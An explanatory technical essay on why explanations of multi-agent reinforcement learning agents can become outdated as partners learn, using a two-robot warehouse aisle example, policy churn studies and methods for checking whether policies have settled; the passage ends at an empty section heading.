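# Explaining the decisions of many learning agents when their environment keeps changing

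## Learning agents, changing environments and kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or players in a video game, do this at once in a shared environment. Explainable reinforcement learning aims to give people a true and usable account of why agents act as they do. This is hard even with one agent, because its behaviour is usually encoded in neural network weights that nobody can read. It is harder when several agents keep learning, because one agent's reasons for acting depend partly on what the others are likely to do. As the others change, an explanation of that agent's behaviour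 may become false even though nobody has altered the agent.

### A single learning agent

Researchers usually describe a single agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation, such as the positions of a warehouse robot and every obstacle around it. At each step the agent takes an action $a$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the numerical reward the agent receives. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

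The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it picks an action: for each state, a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists in changing the network's weights. Engineers save copies along the way, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return in turn defines the action value:

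$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

An action value is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. It therefore depends on the agent's later behaviour as well as on the action itself.

Agents have to estimate these values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses as his basic example, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

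$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right]$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of the fresh one. The fresh estimate, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ available in the new state. Each update uses a past experience as evidence of what the same action will bring next time, which is reasonable only if the environment still responds as it did before. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, therefore call stationarity the key assumption of the model, meaning that the transition probabilities and the distribution of rewards do not change over time. A stationary environment can still be random. Rolls of a fair die are stationary,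 for example, unless the die is swapped for a loaded one halfway through.

### Several agents and one aisle

The usual model for several agents is the stochastic game, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) presents as an extension of the one-agent case. Each agent $i$ has its own actions and reward function, but the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions in the same step. In most versions the agents move simultaneously, so none can see the others' choices before making its own. The joint policy consists of all the agents' policies.

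A partner is any other agent in the same environment, whether it helps or competes. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cooperative, adversarial and mixed settings, but the definitions are the same in all three. They write the action value of agent $i$ as $Q_i(s,a_i \mid \boldsymbol{\pi})$, where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy. The value of an action to one agent therefore depends on how all the agents behave.

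In a constructed example, robots A and B stand at opposite ends of a warehouse aisle with room for only one of them, and each has to reach the other end. At each step a robot may go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets through and the second can cross afterwards. If both go, they block each other in the middle, and if both wait, they lose time. How good each action is depends on what the other robot does and on the rewards the designer has assigned to a crossing, a jam and a delay.

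### The environment as one agent meets it

For robot A, robot B is in effect one more part of the surroundings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the exact form of this idea. Take the real transition probabilities and average them over everything the partners might do, weighting each combination of their actions by the probability that their present policies assign to it:

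$$T_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. The $T$ on the right is the real environment, and the $T_i$ on the left is the environment as agent $i$ experiences it. In the aisle example, if A is agent $i$ and its action is "go", the sum adds the result of both robots going, weighted by the probability that B goes, to the result of A going while B waits, weighted by the probability that B waits.

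Suppose B learns to go nearly always, where it used to wait nearly always. The shelves have not moved, so $T$ is unchanged. But when A chooses "go" in the same state as before, it now mostly ends up in a jam instead of getting through, because the weights in the sum have changed. The environment has become non-stationary for A, which means that the same action in the same state leads to different results or rewards at different times. A change in a partner's policy alters $T_i$ in the states where the policy changed, unless the sum stays the same. That can happen if B shifts probability between two actions that have the same effect, or if changes in two partners' policies happen to cancel.

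*MAT-Agent* (2025) applies the same averaging to rewards and describes the result as "temporarily stationary" as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise states that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents don't change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues conclude that single-agent learning methods suffice even when the other agents act at random, provided that their action probabilities stay fixed. The difficulty therefore comes from the other agents' learning, not from their number or unpredictability.

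How far can $T_i$ move? For two agents there is a simple bound. A lemma in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) establishes that

$$\lVert P_{\pi_1,\pi_2}-P_{\pi_1,\pi_2'}\rVert_\infty \le \lVert \pi_2-\pi_2'\rVert_\infty$$

where $P$ stands for the transition probabilities that result when the agents follow the policies in the subscript. If the partner switches from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_2'$, the transitions shift by no more than the partner's policy did. This is less reassuring than it looks. The bound covers a single step of the task, whereas an action value adds up many steps, and training is a long run of small updates whose effects can accumulate.

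The agent cannot observe any of this directly. It has no access to its partners' policies, so, as Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, two situations may look identical to it even though the likely consequences of its action differ. A person explaining the system can learn more if they have a checkpoint of every agent and a simulator of the environment. They can put the partners' current policies into the formula and calculate those consequences, or at least estimate them by repeated simulation.

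### Partners, the outside world and the agent itself

An explanation may go out of date because the outside world changes, as well as because partners learn. In the formula, a change in the outside world alters $T$ itself, not the weights. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) takes an example from earlier work on single agents, in which a lift controller faces different traffic over the course of a day or a week. Models for this kind of change assume that the environment has a few modes and seldom switches between them. The paper argues that neither assumption fits learning partners, because each combination of their policies is a separate mode and the switching may never stop. Someone explaining the lift controller might prepare one explanation for the morning and another for the evening, but nobody can prepare one for every policy that robot B might adopt as it learns.

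The explained agent's own learning does not make the environment non-stationary for itself. The product in the formula runs over $j \neq i$, so the agent's own policy does not appear in $T_i$, and A can change its policy completely without affecting $T_i$. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction formally. When all agents update their policies, one agent's state transitions change, and the paper splits this change into an exogenous part, caused by the other agents' updates, and an endogenous part, caused by the agent's own. Only the exogenous part breaks the stationarity assumption behind the usual guarantees of improvement.

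For the person explaining, however, the endogenous part matters just as much. If A has learned to go where it used to wait, an explanation of why it waits is out of date. Even where A still takes the same action, the action's value may have changed, because that value depends on what A will do afterwards. B is also learning, and as it adapts to A's new behaviour, it changes A's environment in turn. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this loop with repeated rock-paper-scissors, where one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first reacts to that, and the process may continue without end.

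Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change when a partner updates its policy, even if the agent's own policy and the real environment stay the same. An old explanation may therefore no longer hold even if two checkpoints of the explained agent are identical. If engineers freeze every policy, neither the agent nor its partners can learn, and only the outside world can still change. Most experiments on explanation freeze the policies first, so their results apply to agents that are still learning only with some caution.

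### What each agent can see

An explanation should not appeal to facts the agent had no access to. What an agent has access to depends on how its designers arranged training and execution (the stage when the agents do their work). Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the methods into three schemes.

In centralised training and execution, each agent's action may depend on every agent's information, as if one controller moved all the agents. This allows close coordination but scales badly, because $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ joint actions.

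Centralised training for decentralised execution is the most common scheme. During training, the learning algorithm may use the full state, the joint action or the other agents' policies. During execution, each agent has only its own observations and any messages the designers allow (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Many of these methods pair an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, a second network that estimates values to guide the actor's updates. The critic may use the full state and all agents' actions, $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, while the actor uses only the local observation, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. Engineers discard the critic after training.

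In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Amato notes that this is the only option when no central training phase is possible and the agents have to learn while they operate. It is also the most awkward arrangement to explain, because the policies have no natural point at which they stop changing.

In both schemes with decentralised execution, an agent sees only its own surroundings. Robot A may detect something in the aisle, but it does not know what B can see from the other end or what B is about to do. A single observation often gives an agent too little information, so a good policy usually uses the history of the agent's observations and actions. Amato warns that policies which use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. The true reason A waits may therefore be something it observed ten steps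 earlier.

A centralised critic estimates how good each joint action is, which can help explain whether an action was good. These estimates are only indirect evidence of what the action depended on, because the deployed policy doesn't use the critic. They can also go out of date. According to Papoudakis and colleagues, a critic with access to every agent's observations and actions spares the agents unexpected changes in the dynamics during training. This is true for the next transition, because once the whole joint action is an input, the probabilities are those of the real $T$. But the value still depends on what the partners do in all later steps, so the critic's estimates can become outdated when the partners' policies change.

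### Explaining one decision or a whole pattern of behaviour

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. An individual explanation is of the first kind and gives the reason one agent took, or did not take, one action in one situation. It is often counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened if one action or condition had been different. For example, A waited because it would have met B halfway if it had gone. With more than one agent, a counterfactual explanation always includes a claim about the partner, so it may stop being true when the partner's behaviour changes.

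A summary is a short account of how one agent or a whole team behaves, built from selected or condensed decisions. In the aisle example, a summary might be "B goes first when it carries a load; otherwise the two agents take turns." Because a summary cannot include every decision, many methods first rank decisions by an importance score, a number that measures how much each decision matters.

In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that explanations of isolated actions miss the full complexity of behaviour that extends over time, while summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to be helpful. The gap between the two is wider for a team, because a summary has to cover who does what with whom.

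Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and explains the existing policy. One common technique is to fit a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the network's choices. For an intrinsic explanation, the designers make the policy readable from the start, as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a program. Saulières lists 54 works on directly readable policies and 34 on surrogates, but the first figure somewhat overstates the amount of work on interpretability. Of the 54, 20 concern layered policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones, and only 12 of those 20 were about interpretability.

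The main argument for readable policies is faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the agents do and what their actions depend on. A surrogate can agree with the network in most states and still be wrong about the aisle. This can't happen with a readable policy, because the agent follows the written rule itself. Lin and colleagues also make policies readable to the agents' partners. They write each policy as source code, which a large language model revises in response to the partner's code, but they have tried this only on simple coordination games and one small grid world. Even a perfectly readable rule explains less when there are several agents than when there is one. "Wait if another robot is at the far end" describes exactly what A does, but the reason waiting helps depends on B. If B changes, the rule still describes A correctly, but the reason for it is gone.

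## Why an explanation can stop being true while agents learn

To check an explanation of what the two robots do at the aisle, we need to know their rewards for each outcome. Suppose the designer has set the following rewards for one encounter, with robot A's first and robot B's second.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 5, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the robots jam, each gets a reward of −10. If one goes through while the other waits, the first gets 5 and the one that waits gets 2, because it can cross next. If both wait, each gets 0. The game is symmetric. Each encounter is a complete task, so an action's value is its expected reward.

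### A reason that reverses

Let $q$ be the probability that B goes. Then A's two actions are worth

$$Q_A(\text{go})=-10q+5(1-q)=5-15q \qquad\qquad Q_A(\text{wait})=2q$$

At $q=0.1$, going is worth 3.5 and waiting 0.2. An engineer can truthfully explain that A goes because B nearly always waits, which makes going much better. As B keeps learning, $q$ rises to 0.6. Going is then worth −4 and waiting 1.2, so the same comparison now favors waiting, although A has not changed. The two values are equal at $q=5/17$, about 0.29, so a fairly modest change in B is enough to reverse the comparison. *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence* (2025) calls this the temporal inconsistency problem.

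A's own estimates take time to catch up. Suppose A uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and starts with correct estimates for $q=0.1$. When $q$ jumps to 0.6, its estimate for going moves on average a tenth of the remaining distance towards −4 at each encounter, so its average after $n$ encounters is $-4+7.5\times0.9^n$. The estimate for waiting stays at 0.2 because A never waits. On this average path, the estimate for going drops below 0.2 only after the sixth encounter. Until then A keeps going because that estimate is still the higher one, although going is already the worse choice. An explanation based on those estimates would correctly identify what A's choice depends on but misstate what it leads to.

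### When each robot is the other's reason

If both robots keep learning, they can settle on A going and B waiting, or on B going and A waiting. In the first case A would drop from 5 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 2 to −10 by going, so neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists call such a joint policy a Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms* that a stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has at least one Nash equilibrium but may have several.

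Suppose training ends with A going and B waiting. A goes because B waits, and B waits because A goes. Both explanations are correct, and both pass a counterfactual test, since A would do better to wait if B went. But together they are circular, and with the names swapped they would explain the opposite outcome equally well. The payoffs and current policies explain why the arrangement lasts, but not why A rather than B goes, because the payoffs are symmetric and the policies are what needs explaining.

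The answer lies in the training history. Let $p$ be the probability that A goes, and suppose that each robot adjusts its probability of going in proportion to how much better going currently is than waiting:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=5-17q,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=5-17p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d(p-q)}{dt}=17\,(p-q)$$

Any difference between the robots grows exponentially until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If A starts at 0.21 and B at 0.20, A ends up always going and B always waiting. Swapping the starting values swaps the roles. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both robots go with probability 5/17, but the slightest difference between them leads learning away from it.) The full explanation is therefore historical. A happened to go slightly more often early on, so B learned to wait, which made going even safer for A. The evidence for this is in early checkpoints and training logs,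 not in the final policies. Engineers can also repeat the training with different random seeds. If B ends up going in about half of the runs, the roles are an accident. If A goes in all of them, something missing from the payoff table, such as a faster learning rate, makes the robots unequal.

The same thing can happen with algorithms used in practice. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses value factorisation, a family of methods that build the value of a joint action from separate values for each agent. Several stable points may exist, some of them suboptimal, and the agents' preferred joint action may end up at any of them. That a team has settled on a behaviour is therefore no evidence that it is the best one available.

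Agents that try to predict their partners create another circular dependence. Lin and colleagues describe how robot A has to model what robot B will do, including what B guesses A will do, and so on without a natural end. Both robots also learn these models from past interactions, when the policies they were modelling were already changing.

### How different explanations go out of date

Rules extracted from old trajectories have the same weakness as old action values. Suppose half of the recorded encounters come from a period when A went in 90% of cases, and half from a later period when A had learned to go in only 10%. The pooled record shows A going half of the time, which is true of neither period. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids such mixtures by learning separate rules at successive stages of training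 and comparing them.

Learning algorithms face this problem too, because many of them train on stored experience. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such samples can quickly become outdated when policies change. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a correction that reweights old experience to fit current conditions, and which clearly improved independent Q-learning on one task in the video game StarCraft. The same arithmetic could rescue an explanation. If $q$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, count every old encounter in which B went 6 times, and every one in which B waited 0.4/0.9 times. The old average reward for going then changes from 3.5 to

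$$0.1\times 6\times(-10)+0.9\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\times 5=-4$$

which is the correct present value. But this requires both B's old and its new action probabilities, and if B never went in the old data, there are no such encounters to reweight.

Feature attributions, which divide the credit for a decision among the things the agent observed, can change even if the explained agent does not. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. A feature's credit is how much knowing that feature changes the probability of an action, averaged over the possible combinations of other features. When a feature is unknown, the method averages over the states the agent meets while following its policy. Suppose A observes only whether B is at the far end, and waits exactly when B is there. When A waits, the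 credit for B's presence is 1 minus the share of states in which A waits. If B is at the far end in 20% of the states A meets, the credit is 0.8. If B comes to spend 80% of its time there, the credit falls to 0.2, although A still follows the same rule, which depends only on B's presence.

Beechey and Şimşek developed their method for a single agent whose policy changes as it learns. Estimates from random sampling must be redone whenever the policy changes, and the computation needed for exact calculation doubles with each added feature. They therefore train a separate model to predict the credits and keep refining it as the policy changes. With several agents, the model would also need refining after changes in the agent's partners.

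A counterfactual explanation applies to the time of the decision. Suppose A waited on Monday, when B's probability of going, $q$, was 0.6. Going would have been worth −4 on Monday, whatever B learns afterwards, but that may not be true on Friday. If $q$ has dropped to 0.1 by then and an engineer replays Monday's situation with Friday's checkpoints, going comes out at 3.5 and A's sensible decision looks like an error. Explaining an old decision therefore requires the checkpoints of all the agents from that time.

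Both the content of a summary and the choice of what to include can become outdated. Suppose a summary includes the decisions with the largest gap between the values of the two actions. For A in the aisle, the gap is 3.3 at $q=0.1$, zero at $q=5/17$ and 5.2 at $q=0.6$. As B changes, the aisle drops out of the summary and later returns with the other action recommended. A summary made near $q=5/17$ would omit the aisle just when A's best action is about to change. Veronese and colleagues mention that notable events may also be widely dispersed in non-stationary settings, such as multi-agent ones, which is a further difficulty for methods that select important trajectories or events.

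### Policies that change without improving

In all these cases a policy changes because an agent has learned something, but neural networks also change their choices for no apparent benefit. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single training update changes the action an agent prefers. Using states from the agent's stored experience, they compared the current network with a copy one update older and counted how often the highest-valued action differed. On 15 Atari video games, the average was about 9% per update for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, two quite different agents that both use deep Q-learning. At about 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in each state a million times on average. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the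 preferred action to change in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

Churn also continued late in training, after scores had stopped improving. The preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. In the game Freeway, two runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much lower churn than the run that succeeded, so low churn was not necessarily a good sign.

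Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of training data and when they used learning targets that did not depend on the changing network. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. They suggest that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. An agent's choices can therefore change, and explanations of them can stop being true, even if its partners and the outside world stay the same.

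Much of this change may be harmless. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, the researchers could calculate the true action values. Well after convergence, the preferred action changed mostly in states where the choice made no difference, such as when the ball was still high up. It changed less and less often in states where the choice was critical. An explanation of a critical decision should therefore stay true longer than one of an arbitrary decision. If someone asks why the paddle moved left while the ball was high up, the correct answer may be that moving right would have been just as good.

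With two agents, a choice that makes no difference to one may still matter to the other. When A goes with probability 5/17, both of B's actions give B an expected payoff of 10/17, so B can switch between them without losing anything. But if A goes, B's choice determines whether A earns 5 or loses 10. Schaul and colleagues studied only single agents, so their percentages are indirect evidence about teams and don't measure how often such switches affect another agent.

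They also left open how far churn affects methods that train a policy directly. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in three such methods, PPO, TD3 and SAC, again with single agents. They define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the batch it has just trained on. In their account, unintended changes in estimated values distort the next policy update, changes in the policy distort the next value estimates, and the errors can build up. PPO is meant to keep each policy update small, but it enforces this only for states in the current batch, so the policy may change more for other states. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changes on a separate batch of states, which reduced churn and usually improved performance. For a simulated four-legged walker with a network four times the usual width, the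 final return rose from about 3,014 to 4,917. Such a penalty might also keep explanations accurate for longer, though they did not test this.

### Waiting for convergence

One option is to wait until training has converged, freeze the policies and explain those. *Margin Play* (2026), a simulation of public policy on Brazil's equatorial margin, takes this approach with six learning agents, including an oil operator, a local community and the federal government. It treats convergence as a prerequisite for interpreting the results, and judges it by each agent's return, averaged over 200 episodes. This average levels off after about 2,000 episodes and varies much less after 4,000.

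This solution works well for agents that engineers train in a simulator and then deploy unchanged with the same partners. With every policy fixed, $q$ is constant, and the comparison of 3.5 with 0.2 remains true as long as the aisle and the rewards stay the same. Even a temporary freeze helps. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) trains one vehicle at a time while the others follow a policy frozen for the whole episode. An explanation of which actions benefit the learner then holds for that episode, but not necessarily after the rest of the fleet switches to another policy.

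But a flat return is only weak evidence that the policies have settled. Suppose each episode is one encounter and the robots swap roles every 20 episodes. Each robot's 200-episode average return stays at 3.5, halfway between 5 and 2, while the explanation of A's behaviour reverses with each swap.

It also matters which checkpoint engineers freeze. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) reports a single-agent run in which a successful policy at iteration 18 led to a bad one at iteration 19, so an explanation of the first policy would no longer have applied one iteration later. Retraining on the same saved targets with 100 different random seeds produced policies of widely varying quality, and neither training nor validation error indicated which would perform well.

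Some agents have to keep learning after deployment, and others are outside the engineers' control. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of attackers who vary their behaviour to keep security guards guessing, and the defenders can hardly freeze those attackers. Even where freezing is possible, people who need explanations to debug the training have to wait until it ends. If they keep only the final checkpoints, they also lose the evidence of why A goes and B waits.

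An explanation can also become false when a frozen policy meets a new partner. Suppose A learned to go and B to wait in one training run, and the other way round in a second run. Both runs converged, and the explanations of both pairs are true. Now the warehouse pairs A from the first run with B from the second. Both go, and each loses 10 at every encounter. The two remaining robots both wait and never cross. No weight has changed in any of the four robots, but "it goes because the other one waits" is now false. This is an extreme case of over-fitting to particular partners. Zhang and colleagues list avoiding such over-fitting among the field's goals that still lack theory. They also describe a definition of stable learning that requires convergence only against a specified class of opponents' algorithms, so proving that an agent is stable in this sense gives no assurance about partners outside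 that class. Papoudakis and colleagues discuss training an agent against earlier versions of itself as one remedy, which helps its policy generalise to a broader range of opponents. Those stored versions could also be used to check whether an explanation holds with more than one partner.

Finally, some systems never settle. According to Zhang and colleagues, learning methods based on action values can fail to reach a stationary equilibrium in games that are neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive. Researchers therefore defined a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents repeat a fixed sequence of policies. A frozen copy shows only one phase of the cycle. "It plays scissors because the opponent favours paper" may be true of one frozen copy but false of the next, so a lasting explanation would have to describe the whole cycle. If the policies don't cycle regularly, no such explanation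 is possible. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, warns of multi-agent problems in which "consistency is fleeting" and proposes that explanations of such cases appeal to mathematical impossibility.

### Why centralised training is not enough

Centralised training makes learning easier because a critic that receives both robots' actions only has to learn the four rewards in the table for A (−10, 5, 2 and 0), which are the same at $q=0.1$ and $q=0.6$. A robot that learns alone has to estimate $5-15q$ while $q$ keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues add that, in cooperative tasks, centralised training lets researchers use the mathematical tools of single-agent learning. It simplifies the problem much less when the agents have different goals.

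However, the four rewards do not explain why A goes, because A has to act without seeing B's choice. Its reason must include how likely B is to go, and that probability can change. Centralised training does not resolve the symmetry between the robots either. If the critic evaluates the team's total reward, A going alone and B going alone are both worth 7, and the training history again determines which the team adopts.

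Engineers can use the critic's values to separate the part of the explanation that lasts from the part that can stop being true. "Going is better for A as long as B goes in fewer than 5 out of 17 encounters" is true at every $q$, because it depends only on the rewards. Whether B is currently below that threshold can change, but engineers can recheck it by observing B, without analysing A's network again. The two parts separate this cleanly only because each encounter ends after one step. In a longer task, the threshold also changes when the robots' policies change.

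## Measuring whether the agents' behaviour has settled

A flat return curve is weak evidence that agents have stopped changing, so anyone who has to explain their decisions should compare saved copies of the policies themselves. Engineers should save the checkpoints of all agents at the same moment, because combining Monday's copy of robot A with Friday's copy of robot B creates a joint policy that never existed in training. They should also save the matching version of the environment and some trajectories the agents produced at that point.

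The timing of the copies matters too. If A and B swap roles every 20 episodes and engineers save a copy every 40, each copy shows the same robot going first, and the team looks settled when it isn't. Saving copies at irregular intervals avoids this.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same states

For their study of policy churn, Schaul and colleagues defined the change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ in a state $s$ as

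$$W(\pi,\pi' \mid s)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s)-\pi'(a \mid s)\right|$$

$W$ is the total probability that moves from some actions to others. It is 0 if the policies are identical in that state and 1 if they have no action in common. If A's probability of going at the aisle drops from 0.9 to 0.1, $W$ is 0.8. For agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value, $W$ is either 0 or 1, and its average over a set of states is the share of states in which the preferred action changed.

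Engineers should compare every pair of checkpoints on the same set of states. Otherwise the average may change only because the robots now spend their time in another part of the warehouse. For agents with memory, each entry in the set has to include the preceding observations. The set also becomes outdated, because a team that has learned new behaviour may never return to the old states. Engineers should therefore add recent states from time to time and rerun the older checkpoints on them.

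A small average change can include a complete reversal of the one decision somebody is asking about. If the aisle makes up 1% of the states and A reverses its behaviour only there, the average change is at most 0.01. Small changes in individual agents can also add up to a large change in the team's joint action. If each of ten agents independently changes its preferred action in 5% of states, the joint action changes in $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of states.

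The work on churn showed that some change can be expected even from agents with nothing left to learn. Engineers can tell these fluctuations from real movement in the policy by comparing checkpoints that are further and further apart. If A only alternates between two actions of nearly equal value, checkpoints ten saves apart differ about as much as neighbouring ones. If A's policy is moving in some direction, the difference grows with the gap between checkpoints. If the policy cycles, the difference grows and then shrinks again.

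Flicker isn't necessarily harmless. Schaul and colleagues found that the changes in their Atari agents were not mostly swaps between actions with the same effect. Churn did fall when they used a training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the next best. A reasonable precaution is therefore to list the value gap beside each change and to worry first about changes where the gap is large.

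### What returns miss

Returns are easier to monitor than policies, and engineers can at least use a sudden change in them to decide when to investigate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-agent task in which a speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and a listener has to move to the right landmark. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward.

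Their detector averages the last eight returns, measures how strongly that average has been fluctuating, and raises an alarm when the ten latest values of this measure have a clearly different distribution from earlier ones. It raised about 11 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the reward changed, and its first alarm after the change came 251 episodes later on average. The same statistical test on raw returns detected the change in only one of three runs, after 18,424 episodes. On smoothed returns, without the measure of fluctuation, the test raised its first alarm only 104 episodes after the change, but it had raised about 298 false alarms before the change.

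That apparent speed is probably misleading, because a detector with 298 false alarms in 20,000 episodes raises one about every 67 episodes and would have raised one about as soon if nothing had changed. The full detector would raise a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is better evidence of detection, though it comes from three runs. Both changes were also abrupt and came from outside the team. The detector is designed to respond weakly to gradual changes in the return, which a slowly learning partner is likely to cause.

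Some changes in behaviour do not affect the returns. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, trained two agents on a game in which both earn 1 per step if they both stand in region A, or if one stands in A and the other in B. Any other combination earns nothing. In one training run the pair settled on a fixed arrangement, while in another it kept switching between two. If one agent stays in A, the other earns the same in A as in B, so it can move between them without changing the return.

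A method called MOHBA, which learns from saved trajectories alone, detected the flipping. It assigns each trajectory a short numerical code for the whole team's behaviour and another for each agent's, so that similar behaviour gets similar codes. In the unsettled run, one agent's code stayed the same while the other's kept changing, so an explanation has to cover the second agent's changes.

MOHBA does not need the agents' policies or rewards, so it could also work with partners that belong to another company. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested it on four published checkpoints from a hide-and-seek game, where people had already labelled the behaviour with terms such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". They mixed the trajectories and withheld the labels, and the resulting groups corresponded well to the labels. However, the method requires a lot of storage (25,000 trajectories for a simple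 task with three agents), and it does not name the groups, so somebody still has to watch examples to work out what the agents are doing.

### Learning rules at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, Veronese and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour in words and use four numbers to measure how the description changes. They let the agents act and record each state and the action taken. They then translate every state into facts from a vocabulary that a person chose beforehand, such as "a shelf due for delivery is one cell to the north". A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of if-then rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One rule it found for a warehouse robot was, in effect, "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north".

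The activation rate measures how well the rules match the agent. For an action $a$ and a rule set $H$, it is

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\text{number of steps where the agent took } a \text{ and } H \text{ recommended } a}{\text{number of steps where the agent took } a}$$

Feature coverage is the share of all the conditions in the rules that mention a particular feature $f$:

$$\phi(f)=\frac{\text{number of conditions that mention } f}{\text{number of all conditions}}$$

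Suppose A's rules are "wait if B is at the far end and B is loaded" and "go if B is not at the far end". B's position appears in two of the three conditions, so its coverage is 2/3. Coverage depends only on the text of the rules, not on how often each rule applies.

Syntactic distance compares the wording of two rule sets. If $\mathcal{B}_1$ and $\mathcal{B}_2$ are the sets of rule bodies (the "if" parts) that lead to action $a$, then

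$$\lambda(a;H_1,H_2)=1-\frac{|\mathcal{B}_1\cap\mathcal{B}_2|}{|\mathcal{B}_1\cup\mathcal{B}_2|}$$

If two sets each contain three rule bodies and have two in common, there are four distinct bodies in total, so the distance between the sets is $1-2/4=0.5$. The distance for a whole policy is the average of these distances over all actions.

Semantic distance compares what the rules recommend. If $H(c)$ is the set of actions that $H$ recommends in situation $c$, the distance over $m$ situations is

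$$\bar{\delta}(H_1,H_2)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{|H_1(c_i)\cap H_2(c_i)|}{|H_1(c_i)\cup H_2(c_i)|}\right)$$

The two distances can give different results. If a rule changes from "at most two cells away" to "at most three", its body counts as entirely different under syntactic distance, although the recommendation changes only at exactly three cells. Semantic distance is more useful for judging whether behaviour has settled. In a single-agent driving task, Veronese and colleagues found that semantic distance approached its final level more steadily than syntactic distance.

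### The warehouse and the adversary

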